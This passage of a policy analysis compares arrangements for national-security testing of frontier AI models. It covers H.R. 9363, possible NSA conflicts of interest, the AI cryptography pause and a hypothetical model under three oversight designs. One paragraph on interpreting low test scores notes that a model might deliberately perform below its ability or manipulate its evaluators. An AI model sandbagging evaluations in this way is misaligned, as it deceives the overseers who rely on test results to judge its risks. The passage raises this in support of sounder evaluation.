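A House bill, H.R. 9363, would give the Commerce center a basis in law. The House Science Committee advanced it on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains the following provisions on the five dimensions of independence.

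| Dimension | What the bill provides |
| --- | --- |
| Place in the hierarchy | The center stays in NIST, and the Commerce Secretary appoints its director |
| Money and staff | Congress may provide $20 million a year, and the center can hire up to 15 experts outside the usual rules |
| Access to data | Developers sign voluntary agreements |
| Right to publish | The director may publish evaluations, but needs a developer's consent to disclose information it supplied |
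| Kind of gate | None, and the center gets no power to regulate |

The bill would make the center harder to abolish, but a later administration could still underfund it. The whole section would also expire after five years. The consent rule could be a serious weakness, because the bill leaves unclear whether a score from testing a developer's model counts as the developer's information.

The bill's most useful provision may be the one giving the center 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers. Developers could then see at least one federal definition of a model with national security implications. The bill does not change the NSA's role, so the classified threshold would remain.

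The bill's sponsors wanted more money for the center, but a House rule stopped them from going above $20 million, according to Transformer. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million and required developers to hire auditors licensed by the center, although developers could have ignored the auditors' recommendations. In July, House members introduced a separate bill, taken from that draft, that proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

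### How might the NSA be biased?

There is no public evidence that the NSA has skewed an assessment of an AI model. Its interests suggest several ways it might, but these are inferences.

If the NSA wants longer exclusive access, it has a reason to set the threshold low, so that more models count as covered, and to use all 30 days of early access each time.

The NSA might also want to keep secret any new flaws that a model finds during testing. Defense One reports that the agency's deputy director has promised that people will check that its use of AI complies with the law. But keeping a flaw secret can be legal, so this promise would not remove the conflict.

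On the other hand, the NSA might exaggerate a danger or warn about it too early. It defends military networks, and its leaders would face blame if an enemy used an American model to break into those networks.

The encryption scare provides some evidence on these possibilities. The NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at any significant findings from AI codebreaking, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story that cites two anonymous sources. Other proposed rules would require security clearances for sensitive work and limit customers' ability to look for weaknesses in encryption. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused their AI cryptography research at the agency's request. It is unclear whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

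A first look would help a codebreaking agency, which could read foreign messages until the weakness became public. It would also help a defensive agency that needed time to prepare a fix, so the proposal alone does not show which motive is stronger.

The December warning suggests that the NSA takes defense seriously, since it alerted foreign governments as well as Americans. But three companies already knew about the problem, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work. If the secret was unlikely to last, the NSA gave up less by announcing it.

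OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to control this research because encryption is a special case. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would simply do the work themselves, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

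### How well do the older cases apply?

The NSA wants models that hack well, so it has good reason to measure a model's hacking ability accurately, unlike the Army's testers, who had a reason to overlook the M1A2 tank's faults. The NSA's conflict of interest instead affects where it sets the threshold, whom it tells about the results and how soon.

The Dual_EC_DRBG affair is therefore a closer precedent than the tank, because in that case the NSA very probably kept what it knew to itself. An outside office that only repeated the NSA's measurements might agree with all of them and still miss what the agency withheld. The office would also have to see which flaws the model found and what the agency did about them.

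A low score is harder to interpret for an AI model than for most older technologies. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in 5 percent of its attempts. A tester who lets it try ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing no successes. With 100 attempts, that chance falls below 1 percent, and a real attacker might make thousands. A low score might also mean that the model deliberately performed below its ability, and CSIS wants reviewers to allow for models that manipulate their evaluators. A second tester is especially valuable here because it may try methods the first did not.

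A model can also become better at hacking after testing, even if its weights stay the same, when a user gives it new tools or instructions. A 30-day test cannot cover all of these. CSIS supports the test but also wants reviews after release that are less formal and involve academics and nonprofits. The VA's patient records served a similar purpose for drugs.

The voluntary program gives developers more power over their tester than drug companies have over the FDA. A drug company has to show the FDA its data to sell a drug, while an AI developer can legally leave the program if the tester becomes too strict. In practice, refusing to be tested may be difficult. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If this is right, the government has something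 close to a veto, but no statute defines when it can use that power or how a company can appeal.

Finally, some results may be too dangerous to publish. For weapons, DOT&E could put sensitive details in a classified version of its report and publish the rest. This should usually work for AI too, since an attacker learns little from reading that a model completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts.

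The encryption case shows the limits of this approach. OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Even so, the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the December 2 announcement. Saying that an attack is possible can also encourage others to look for it. Delaying publication often gives people enough time to repair a problem, but weaknesses in encryption can take years to fix.

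### One model under three designs

Suppose a company called Larkfield has an unreleased model, Heron. Larkfield gives the government access on May 1 and plans to give trusted partners access on May 31. In the first week of testing, Heron completes a difficult simulated attack. It also discovers a flaw in a router that both American hospitals and foreign ministries use.

Suppose the NSA judges the model alone. It runs its classified tests, and its director decides that Heron is a covered model. Larkfield learns only the reasons the agency chooses to share. The NSA can tell the router's maker about the flaw at once, or argue within the government for keeping it secret. Larkfield or its partners might find the same flaw with the same model, so the secret may last only a few weeks. That is still long enough for the NSA to copy a great many files from a ministry, or for a foreign spy agency that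 knows about the flaw to copy as many from a hospital.

**Civilian tester with NSA help.** The Commerce center receives Heron on May 1, and the NSA lends it specialists and a realistic test network. The center decides whether Heron is covered, and its rules require it to report every flaw to the maker of the affected product. The NSA gets Heron for its own use on May 31, along with the other partners. The center publishes the score when Heron is released. The borrowed specialists would still know about the router flaw, so the center would need to bar them from telling colleagues who break into networks. The NSA might also refuse to lend its best tests, because they could reveal its methods.

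**NSA with an outside checker.** The NSA tests Heron and decides whether it is covered, but an FFRDC receives the model on the same day as the agency, and a full record of the agency's tests. The FFRDC repeats some of those tests and adds its own. If the FFRDC disagrees with the decision, or if the NSA has not reported the router flaw within two weeks, the FFRDC must tell CISA and the intelligence committees in Congress. The public gets a page with the score and the FFRDC's opinion of the test.

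| | NSA alone | Civilian tester with NSA help | NSA with an outside checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sees Heron first | NSA | Commerce center and borrowed NSA staff | NSA and the checker |
| Who decides whether it is covered | NSA director | Commerce center | NSA director |
| What happens to the router flaw | NSA can argue for secrecy | Center tells the maker | NSA can argue for secrecy, but the checker reports a delay |
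| What the public learns | Perhaps nothing | Score and general methods | Score and the checker's opinion |
| Main weakness | Nobody outside can catch errors | The center is small and needs the NSA's cooperation | The checker may depend on the Pentagon for work |

The civilian design protects the hospitals best, but it would need a much larger center and a rule requiring the NSA to share its tests. An outside checker could start sooner, because the NSA already has the job and some FFRDCs already have the facilities. The checker would need the right to report to Congress, because otherwise the Pentagon could silence it by ending its contract.

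The best design may also depend on what a model can do. If Heron could break widely used encryption, there would be a strong case for letting the NSA see it first, because the agency has unmatched expertise and a leak could do enormous harm. But after Dual_EC_DRBG, cryptography is also the field where the government has the most reason to have someone else check the NSA's claims.
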